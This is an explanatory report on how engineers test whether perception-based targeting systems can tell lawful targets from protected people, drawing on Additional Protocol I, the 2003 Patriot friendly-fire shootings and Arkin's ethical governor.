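# Testing whether perception-based targeting systems can tell lawful targets from protected people and objects

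## What the law asks a targeting system to tell apart, and how engineers test for it

Perception-based targeting systems are weapons and targeting aids that identify targets using data from a camera, radar or infrared sensor. A model called a learned recogniser, usually a neural network, uses patterns learned from training examples to label the data as a tank, lorry, person or nothing of interest. Some systems pass the label to a human who decides what to do, and others can open fire based on it.

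The law of armed conflict requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. This duty, called distinction, was written for commanders and soldiers and contains no numbers. To show that a recogniser is fit for use, an engineer needs a discrimination requirement, which restates part of distinction as a measurable condition that a system can pass or fail. It is an open question whether anyone can write such a requirement without losing the law's purpose, and whether the methods used to certify ordinary safety-critical software can show that a learned recogniser meets it.

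For decades, autonomous weapons rarely had to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of the duty to check targets, gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy put into service in 1980. Phalanx searches, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement, but navies have used Phalanx and similar weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Learned recognisers make it possible to use such weapons against a wider set of targets, in places where civilians live.

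### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies to international armed conflicts. Its basic rule, Article 48, requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a person can lose protection and later regain it. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

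Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. Of the four grounds in the first part, a sensor has a fair chance of recognising only an object's nature, as with a battle tank. A school that soldiers have turned into an ammunition store may look the same from the air as it did before, and a bridge may become a military objective because of who is about to cross it. Civilians are also defined by exclusion, as everyone who is not a member of the armed forces or similar groups. Categories defined this way are hard for a recogniser to learn, because it learns a class from examples that have something in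 common.

The law also protects some fighters. Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This means someone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. A hostile act or an attempt to escape ends the protection. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. Article 42 protects a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress during the descent, but it does not protect airborne troops. No camera could tell the two apart from the figure alone, because both appear as a human shape under a canopy. Civilians, medical units and fighters who have surrendered are all protected persons or objects, meaning that the law forbids anyone to attack them.

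Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a house, school or place of worship for military purposes must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and states have set different thresholds. The United Kingdom, according to Sari, applies it only where doubt is substantial. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Under the much stricter commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the treaty's first drafts, even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information. Many writers reject this standard as unrealistic.

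Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm a misidentification would do. If so, no single number in a specification can represent the legal standard. Of the national wordings of that standard, only Norway's translates directly into a probability (above one half), and it applies to one decision by one attacker. How often a weapon may be wrong over thousands of decisions is a separate dispute.

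Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* obliges the people planning or ordering an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that each target is a military objective, and neither civilian nor under special protection. If it later becomes apparent that they were wrong, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The negotiators rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, so Sari reads the duty as one of conduct, not result. An attacker who made every feasible check and was still mistaken has not broken this rule. A recogniser's error rate is therefore evidence of how good one of the checks was, but it cannot by itself prove a breach or compliance.

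Sari divides the duty into four steps: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that what is about to be struck is the target assessed in the earlier steps. The last step is easy to overlook. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but the attacker still has to verify that the shape on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. Article 57 also requires attackers to refrain where they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, a judgement they would still have to make even if the system recognised every object correctly.

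### States outside the treaty

The ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (June 2024) listed 174 parties to the Protocol, and the number has since reached 175. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. As treaty law, the Protocol does not bind these six states, so Article 36 does not require them to review new weapons for legality.

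Much of the treaty's content also binds states that have not ratified it, through custom, meaning rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires them to. The ICRC's online casebook describes the rules on the conduct of hostilities as existing in parallel in customary law, both for wars between states and for conflicts within one. It cites the ICRC's own study of custom for the rule that civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Sari considers the duty to verify targets customary too. American and Israeli programmes therefore have to account for distinction and target verification, whatever their governments have ratified. It is less certain that the two presumptions on doubt are customary, because even the treaty's parties disagree widely about what those presumptions require.

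### From a sensor reading to an engagement

Suppose a drone with an infrared camera is flying over a rural road at dusk, and one frame shows a patch warmer than the tarmac around it.

In the first step, detection, software marks a patch of the image as something other than background. Later steps can't recover what detection misses, so if it marks a vehicle but not the wounded man lying beside it, the man is never labelled. In the next step, classification, a recogniser gives the patch a score for each of its classes, say 0.83 for "armoured vehicle". The score looks like a probability, but engineers have to measure its calibration, which is how closely the scores match the actual success rate. If the recogniser is well calibrated, about 83 of every 100 patches that score 0.83 for "armoured vehicle" are armoured vehicles.

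Tracking links the patch in one frame to patches in the following frames, so that the system can treat them as one object with a speed and a direction. When two vehicles pass each other under trees, the tracker can link a patch showing one vehicle to a patch showing the other, and a label that was correct for the first ends up on the second. That is a failure of Sari's fourth step, even though the recogniser made no error.

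Nomination puts the tracked object forward for attack. In NATO's deliberate targeting cycle, as Sari describes it, staff first develop a file on a candidate, check the quality of the intelligence and validate the target, which includes asking whether it is a lawful military objective. They nominate it only after these checks, and rank it against others for the commander's approval. Before firing, the crew must still positively identify the object in view, by eye or by other means, as the validated target. For targets that turn up too late for this process, NATO has a shorter procedure called dynamic targeting, which applies the same kinds of criteria less formally and in less time. Engagement, the use of force, is the last step.

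A person can intervene at any of these points, or before the first. Before the drone takes off, planners choose the kind of target, the area and the hours. An analyst can look at the image after classification, as in Project Maven, an American programme that runs computer vision on drone video and satellite images and passes the results to people. A commander can reject a nominated target. At engagement, the operator may have to press the trigger, or may only be able to stop a weapon that will otherwise fire. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take the United States definition of an autonomous weapon system as the model of the standard view. That definition includes the second arrangement, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Sari warns that some automated processes leave the operator little to do except confirm, so human involvement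 can be more limited than a diagram suggests.

Lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify a target must be met if the weapon itself selects the individual target. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete verification before launch. He argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the particular object and at launch the operator has chosen only a category. The wording of Article 57, which refers to "objectives to be attacked", supports him. If he is right, part of the duty must be met after launch, when the recogniser may be the only thing examining the object, so legal compliance may depend on how well it performs.

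### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verify" differently from Article 57. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that the specified system does what is needed in the conditions where people will use it.

A household smoke alarm shows the difference between meeting a specification and working in use. The specification might require the alarm to sound within 30 seconds once the smoke in a test chamber reaches a stated density, which a technician can verify with a stopwatch. But an alarm that passes this test could still fail to warn a family. The chamber smoke might come from burning wood, while a smouldering sofa gives off smoke that the sensor hardly registers. Or toast might set the alarm off so often that the family takes out the battery. Repeating the chamber test would not reveal either problem,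 so someone has to check how the alarm is used and performs in homes.

The specification for a recogniser might require it to label at least 95 per cent of armoured vehicles correctly in a stored set of images. Verification means running the images and counting the correct labels. Validation is harder, because someone has to show that the images represent the conditions in which the system will operate, including the places, weather and surroundings. Engineers call the stated range of such conditions the operating envelope. Someone also has to check whether "armoured vehicle" was the right category to look for. An army's medical service may use armoured ambulances, and a recogniser that labels one "armoured vehicle" meets the specification but directs a weapon at a protected object.

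With conventional software, an engineer can compare each piece of code with a written statement of what it should do. A perception-based targeting system has no equivalent statement for recognizing a tank, because nobody has written down what a tank looks like in every light and from every angle. The training examples stand in for that statement, so much of what engineers would normally settle by verification depends on whether the examples were the right ones.

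### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Engineers count errors with a confusion matrix, a table that compares what was really there with the label the system gave. The invented counts below cover 1,000 encounters, 200 with real targets and 800 with protected objects. The system labels anything that scores 0.5 or more as a target.

| What was really there | Labelled "target" | Labelled "not a target" | Total |
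|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real target | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Protected object | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system labels as targets, here 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. The false target rate is the share of encounters with protected people or objects in which the system labels them as targets, here 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. Overall accuracy is 94 per cent, but this figure does not show how many errors were false targets, the 40 cases that matter most under the law.

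The cut-off of 0.5 is the decision threshold, and the designer can move it. Suppose that at 0.8 the system labels only 150 of the real targets and 8 of the protected objects as targets. The detection rate drops to 75 per cent and the false target rate to 1 per cent. At 0.3, it might label 194 real targets and 120 protected objects as targets, giving rates of 97 per cent and 15 per cent. With the same recogniser, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a recogniser or sensor that separates the two groups better.

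The Protocol forbids attacking civilians but does not oblige an army to hit every tank. Even so, a usable discrimination requirement has to set both the false target rate and the missed target rate at the same threshold, because a system that never labels anything as a target would satisfy a limit on false targets alone.

An operator also can't judge from the two rates alone how far to trust a label. In the table, the system labeled 220 encounters "target", and 40 of those labels were wrong, a little under one in five. At the same rates, in a place with 20 real targets and 980 protected objects, it would correctly label 18 of the targets and mistakenly label 49 of the protected objects as targets. Nearly three in four of its "target" labels would then be wrong.

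### Logical faults and distributional failures

Conventional software usually fails because of errors in its logic. For example, a tracking program might mishandle longitude at the 180th meridian, where the value jumps from plus 180 to minus 180, so that every track crossing the line leaps to the other side of the map. The fault occurs on every copy of the program whenever the same condition arises. Engineers can therefore reproduce it, find the line of code, correct it and confirm the fix with a few well-chosen tests.

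The code around a learned recogniser can contain faults like that, but the recogniser more typically suffers from distributional failure, meaning that its error rate depends on the mix of situations it meets. Suppose that 700 of the 800 protected objects were cars and 100 were tractors pulling trailers. The system mislabelled 14 of the cars (2 per cent) and 26 of the tractors (26 per cent), which makes up the 40 errors in the table. Then harvest begins, and half of the protected vehicles on the road are tractors. Out of 800 vehicles, the system will now mislabel about 8 cars and 104 tractors, so the false target rate rises from 5 per cent to 14 per cent even though the code is the same. Engineers call this difference between the mix in training or testing and the mix in use distribution shift. They can estimate its effect here because the test data included tractors, but they have no error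 rate for a kind of vehicle that never appeared in the test.

In a sense, each error made by most recognisers also has a triggering condition, because these systems are fixed once training ends and the same pixels produce the same wrong label every time. But nobody can state that condition in a form that predicts the next error. "A tractor with a trailer" is too broad, since the system labelled 74 of those 100 correctly. Repair is also less certain. Engineers can retrain the model on more tractors, but retraining changes its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to measure all the rates again.

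In war, the mix also changes because opponents change it deliberately. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* forbids fighters to feign civilian status to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but it expressly allows camouflage and decoys. An opponent who learns which features a recogniser uses may therefore try to make tanks look like something else, and can do so lawfully.

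## The Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

Software that follows its written rules correctly can still select the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot, the United States Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's computer sorted radar tracks using criteria that engineers had programmed in, rather than a learned recogniser. The duty of distinction does not cover an army's own aircraft, but the error has the same form as an attack on a protected object, because the system labelled as a target something its users must not hit.

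A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers watch the tracks on screens. Each track carries a symbol for its class, such as aircraft, tactical ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radar transmitters). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist to describe its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only when an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among far more objects that are easy to confuse.

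According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the task force judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

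### The Tornado, 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes, which includes the crew's minute to decide.

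Before firing, the battery had queried the track with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. Two of the five IFF modes were relevant, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The Board thought the most likely reason was a power supply failure, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have stopped the battery from classifying the Tornado as a missile and firing at it.

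American and British officials gave different weight to the transponder failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Board's findings support him, since the silent transponder led to a launch only because the criteria for identifying a missile were loose enough for a jet to meet them.

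### The F/A-18, 2 April

Ten days later two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary of its inquiry, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told its battalion's command centre, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, detected the same supposed missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

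*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, says the crew's screens showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit their own position. No published account gives a measured time for the crew's decision, but Riggs's sources describe it as a matter of seconds. The public accounts also don't give the result of any IFF query.

Accounts of the F/A-18 shooting disagree about what the radar was tracking. Central Command described a real aircraft that operators mistook for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a false track where there was no object. In this account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, offers a possible explanation.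 When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Riggs, who was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, repeatedly saw false missiles appear on its screens. He cites an internal Army report describing similar trouble at a battery in Jordan, which nobody warned the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about.

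### Sorting the causes

A fault against the specification occurs when equipment fails to do what its specification requires, and verification exists to find such faults. A fault in the specification occurs when equipment does what the specification requires but the requirement is wrong. Equipment may also be used in conditions in which nobody has tested it, so its makers have no evidence about how it will behave. The table uses these three categories to sort the eight contributory factors that the RAF Board listed for the Tornado and the three wider shortfalls that the Defense Science Board identified. Neither body sorted its findings this way, and some do not fit neatly.

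| Cause | What the inquiry found | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| **RAF Board** | | |
| Missile classification criteria | Generic criteria fitted a descending Tornado | In the specification |
| Rules of engagement | They did not prevent a self-defence launch at a misclassified friendly aircraft | In the specification, taking the rules as part of the system |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system; they practised on generic threats and had little practice with false alarms | In the specification of the crew's task |
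| Battery operating on its own | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States | Probably use outside tested conditions |
| Battery's IFF procedures | Mode 1 codes were missing, perhaps because of the poor communications | Unclear: a lapse in following procedure or a gap in it |
| Tornado's transponder | It had a fault unknown to the aircrew | Against the specification; the missing cockpit warning may be a fault in it |
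| Routing and airspace control | Return procedures took no account of where Patriot batteries were | In the specification of the air operation |
| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | In the specification of the aircrew's task |
| **Defense Science Board** | | |
| Mode 4 IFF across the force | It performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises | Unclear |
| Links between air defence systems | Systems could not reliably share tracks or match them | Unclear |
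| Operating protocol, displays and software | A largely automatic design for heavy missile attacks was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft | Use outside the conditions it was designed for |

The classification criteria are the clearest fault in the specification. The computer compared the Tornado's flight profile with its stored description of an anti-radiation missile, registered no IFF reply, and classified the aircraft as a missile, as its criteria required. A verification test using the same track, with "anti-radiation missile" as the expected answer, would have passed. Coverage testing, which measures how much of a program's code the tests exercise, would not have exposed the fault either, because the code could all run as intended. The fault was in the description, which was based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and also matched a jet coming in to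 land. The Board wanted tighter criteria based on the known Iraqi threat. Tightening them would have carried a risk, as raising a decision threshold does, because a missile outside the narrower description might reach the battery.

An engineer could have found this overlap on paper by comparing the criteria with the flight profile of a jet returning to base. If the system had used a learned recogniser instead, engineers would probably have found the same confusion only by testing the recogniser on descending jets.

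Realistic trials had already revealed the problem with Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had handled the human side of the system, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Later software upgrades did not fully address this, and operator training did not cover it. *Machine Failing* reports that the tests had identified the specific risk of confusing aircraft with anti-radiation missiles. It attributes the problem to a development process in which users try the system only near the end, when redesign is slow and expensive. The Tornado case therefore shows the limits of checking software against its specification, but it does not show that testing was powerless, since testers had found the weakness and the Army went to war without fully fixing it.

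There is better reason to think that the tests missed something in the case of the F/A-18. The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported for 2004 that testers had only one flight simulator during Patriot's initial operational test, so they could examine only one battery at a time. If the ghost tracks came from neighbouring radars following the same aircraft, a test of a single battery could not have produced them. According to DOT&E, the first operational test to present a battalion with the combined air picture from two batteries came around 2010. Testing against anti-radiation missiles, the class involved in the Tornado shooting, was also slow. DOT&E reported for 2016 that the Army had postponed a flight test against one until 2021 because it had no target to use.

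The mix of traffic mattered as much as the number of radars. The Defense Science Board compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. Two shootings in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, which would look like an excellent false target rate in a specification. But real targets were so rare that those two shootings made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units listed in Hawley's 2007 review of the war. The comparison is crude, since one flight might pass several radars and not every wrong label led to a launch.

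Nobody outside the classified inquiries can tell what kind of failure was central to the F/A-18 case. The software may have combined radar returns in a way its specification forbade, the specification may have omitted what to do when several radars follow one aircraft, or the requirement may have been sound but the conditions untested. Central Command's summary did not explain the misclassification. The Defense Science Board task force's full report is classified, and the task force acknowledged in its public summary that investigators often had too little data to determine exact causes. One possible reason, according to Riggs, is that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Similarly, the task force called Mode 4's poor performance a known deficiency but did not state whether the equipment fell short of its specification or met one that was too weak.

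### Why a power to veto did not repair the classification

In both shootings, people could have stopped the launch after the system mislabeled the aircraft. A veto helps only if the operator has some reason to doubt the label, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none. They saw a missile symbol and no IFF reply, but the missing reply was already one of the criteria behind the symbol, so it could not serve as an independent check. A view of the wider airspace might have helped, but their link to battalion headquarters ran by radio through a nearby battery. Waiting might also have helped, since the RAF Board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, the Patriot crew could have been killed while they waited.

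The Board found that the Army had also taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board likewise found that operators had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on a machine's output automation bias. Hawley argues that the Army's routine drills and inexperienced staffing had made crews prone to this error, so he is reluctant to blame the operators.

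Having more people look at the same label did not prevent the F/A-18 from being shot down. Central Command found that the matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Such agreement is good evidence only when the observers can be wrong independently. If interference between the radars created the track, the reports were not independent, because they all came from the same error.

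According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Operators could still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not done so, a criticism Hawley calls hindsight.

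The best evidence that a veto can work comes from the same night. Riggs's sources say that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 change to a missile symbol on its display and had orders to fire. Its officers had more time, looked at the flight data and held their fire. The crew that shot down White could have checked whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The next day that crew saw 15 missile symbols at once and fired at none of them, because they no longer trusted the system. They were apparently right, but a crew that disbelieves every symbol would not defend against a real missile.

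The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews probably would not have cut the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information. Hawley wants much better training, but he also thinks people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, which is a problem for any policy that relies on human judgment, such as United States Directive 3000.09. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so by Hawley's account the order effectively took Patriot out of the war.

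The Army later added oversight of launch decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. In its report for 2014, DOT&E wrote that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It added that managers had no money to fix this and had chosen to accept the risk to the test results.

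## The ethical governor and later attempts to write the law as logic

Patriot's computer sorted radar tracks by written criteria for recognising a missile. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to give armed robots written criteria for a lawful attack. He set out a design in a 2007 technical report and then in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The design's central component, the ethical governor, sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and blocks any use of force that does not satisfy its rules. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe bounds.

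### When the governor permits force

The governor applies prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. Obligations come from the rules of engagement alone, and each describes a target that the mission requires the robot to attack. Call the active prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and the active obligations O₁ to Oₘ, each of them true or false of a proposed attack. The rule is then:

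permit = ¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The governor permits an attack only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. An attack that breaks no rule is still blocked if no obligation requires it, so a robot with no obligations never fires. Communications of the ACM notes that people have to write those obligations. A separate component lets a person override the robot and stop it.

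Arkin's team put one check before this rule and another after it. In the first, the perception system must give each candidate target a class and a certainty, and the certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. In the second, a routine estimates the collateral damage and searches for a weapon and release point that keep the damage acceptable.

### A convoy beside a hospital

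Arkin's team tried a prototype in a robot simulator. In one scenario, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a full apartment building is to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. For the demonstration, the team set the drone's control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so the software orders an attack and the order goes to the governor.

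The governor first turns the available data into statements, such as "target is within the kill zone". It then checks the prohibitions on attacking outside the mission area and on attacking cultural property or hospitals. None applies to the convoy itself. Finally, it checks the obligations. Because "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, the formula yields permission.

The damage routine now starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and tries different release points. It rejects those where the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It also rejects those where the blast would damage the apartment building, based on a table that sets four levels of collateral damage against five levels of military need. The convoy is at the second level of need, which allows low damage but not medium. The routine eventually finds a release point that spares both buildings, and the governor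 permits the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die, which the table allows.

In the other published scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because its rules treat a cemetery as a cultural landmark.

These runs tested whether the software, given correct facts, reached the answer its rules implied. They did not test whether a drone could establish the facts, because in both scenarios it had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin's team called accurate discrimination a major assumption of the research, and invented the weapon data and the table of acceptable damage. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes Arkin's 2007 assessment that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

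### A later model built from the treaty

Arkin drew on just war theory as well as law. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, started from NATO's targeting cycle and wrote its legal tests as formulas. In an earlier position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, they had argued for combining learned and rule-based parts. In their model, the "cognitive" part lists possible attacks, predicts the results and gives each a value for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. Machine learning could do much of this. The "reasoning" part then applies the legal tests. They want explicit rules there so that an investigator can later see why an attack passed.

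An attack must pass five tests. It must be proportionate, keep civilian harm as low as the options allow, comply with weapons treaties and serve the commander's goals. The fifth test is Article 57(3) of the Protocol, which requires an attacker who can choose between targets offering similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

An earlier function handles distinction by removing any attack aimed at a protected person or object. Zurek and colleagues take this function as "granted", though they say building it would need sophisticated recognition. They expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but consider direct participation in hostilities much harder to identify. Their formulas, like Arkin's, therefore apply only after something else has separated lawful targets from protected people and objects.

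They see assigning values to military advantage and civilian harm as the main difficulty. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is less clear how much worse it is to destroy a museum full of art than a hotel with civilians inside. One proposal is to have people score many possible outcomes and train a model on the scores. The legal tests would then depend on a second learned model with errors of its own.

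### What logic can establish

Written rules let a lawyer compare each line of logic with its source. Every rule in Arkin's prototype lists its origin, a description in words and a logical form. For the cemetery, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The programmers had made the rule stricter than the law they cited, since soldiers standing near a monument may still be lawful targets. A reader can see this by comparing the two entries, but if a neural network had learned the same restriction from examples, nobody could find it by reading the network's weights.

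Formulas also allow consistency checks, and the proportionality test that Zurek and colleagues published shows why such checks matter. In the test, A is the expected military advantage and C is the expected well-being of civilians, which falls as harm to them rises. As printed, an attack passes if A ≤ p × C, where p is a constant. If p is 2 and C is 3, an attack with an advantage of 5 passes, because 5 is less than 6, but an attack with an advantage of 8 and the same effect on civilians fails. This is wrong because extra military advantage with no extra harm can't make a proportionate attack disproportionate. The error is probably a slip, because their test for minimising harm looks for the highest value of A × C, which correctly rises with military advantage and falls with civilian harm. A program could find the error quickly, but only after a person had written down the principle for it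 to check.

The strongest result that logic offers is a proof covering every case. Suppose the orders are to attack military vehicles, but never outside a set zone and never near a hospital. Let M stand for "military vehicle", Z for "inside the zone" and H for "near a hospital":

permit = M ∧ Z ∧ ¬H

Three symbols have eight combinations of true and false, and the governor permits an attack in only one, when M and Z are true and H is false. Checking all eight proves that it never permits an attack when M is false or H is true. Thirty symbols have about a billion combinations, which a computer can still check, and modern logic solvers can often handle far more without listing them. No finite set of flight trials could cover every case.

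### The symbol and the vehicle

The proof is about the symbol M, and a recogniser sets whether M is true or false. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the zone, all far from any hospital, and 100 of them are military. The recogniser labels 95 of the military vehicles correctly but labels 18 of the 900 civilian ones "military", a false target rate of 2 per cent. The governor then permits 113 attacks, and 18 of them, about one in six, are on civilian vehicles. All 18 satisfy the formula, so none contradicts the proof. The proof guarantees only that the governor follows its inputs, so the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle still depends on the recogniser.

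H can also be wrong because it probably comes from a map. If a clinic opens after the map was made, the governor receives no statement about it and H stays false. The designer could instead treat missing information as a reason to hold fire, in keeping with the Protocol's presumptions in cases of doubt. The governor would then need positive evidence that no clinic was nearby, which it might seldom have.

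Arkin's team described the governor as a bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. On questions of distinction, that opinion has little independence, because the governor and the control software rely on the same identification of the target. The design allows outside intelligence to correct the identification, but the team had not yet decided how.

### Which legal terms a sensor can supply

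"Military vehicle" is one of the easier symbols for a system to set to true or false. The table sorts some of the law's terms by what a system would need in order to set them.

| Legal term | What a sensor may show | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly observable** | | |
| Object that is military by nature, such as a tank | Shape, heat, radar return | A check for protected versions, such as armoured ambulances |
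| Medical vehicle displaying its emblem | The emblem, if it is visible | Some check against misuse |
| **Needs context** | | |
| Object that is military by location, purpose or use | A school or a bridge | Intelligence about who is using it or will use it |
| Person parachuting from an aircraft in distress | A figure under a canopy | Knowledge of what happened to the aircraft |
| Member of the armed forces | Clothing, a weapon | Knowledge of the group the person belongs to |
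| **Needs judgment** | | |
| Surrender | Raised hands, a white cloth | Whether the person clearly means to surrender |
| Direct participation in hostilities | Digging, driving, carrying | What the act contributes to the fighting, and whether it has ended |
| Definite military advantage | Almost nothing | The value of the attack to the operation at that moment |
| Excessive civilian harm | Some of the people nearby | A weighing of expected harm against advantage |

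A case can also move from one group to another. A soldier who drops his rifle and walks forward with raised hands in daylight is easy to classify, while a wounded man moving one arm in a ditch is not. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions. That claim may be too broad to last, because engineers can train a model on some of those clues.

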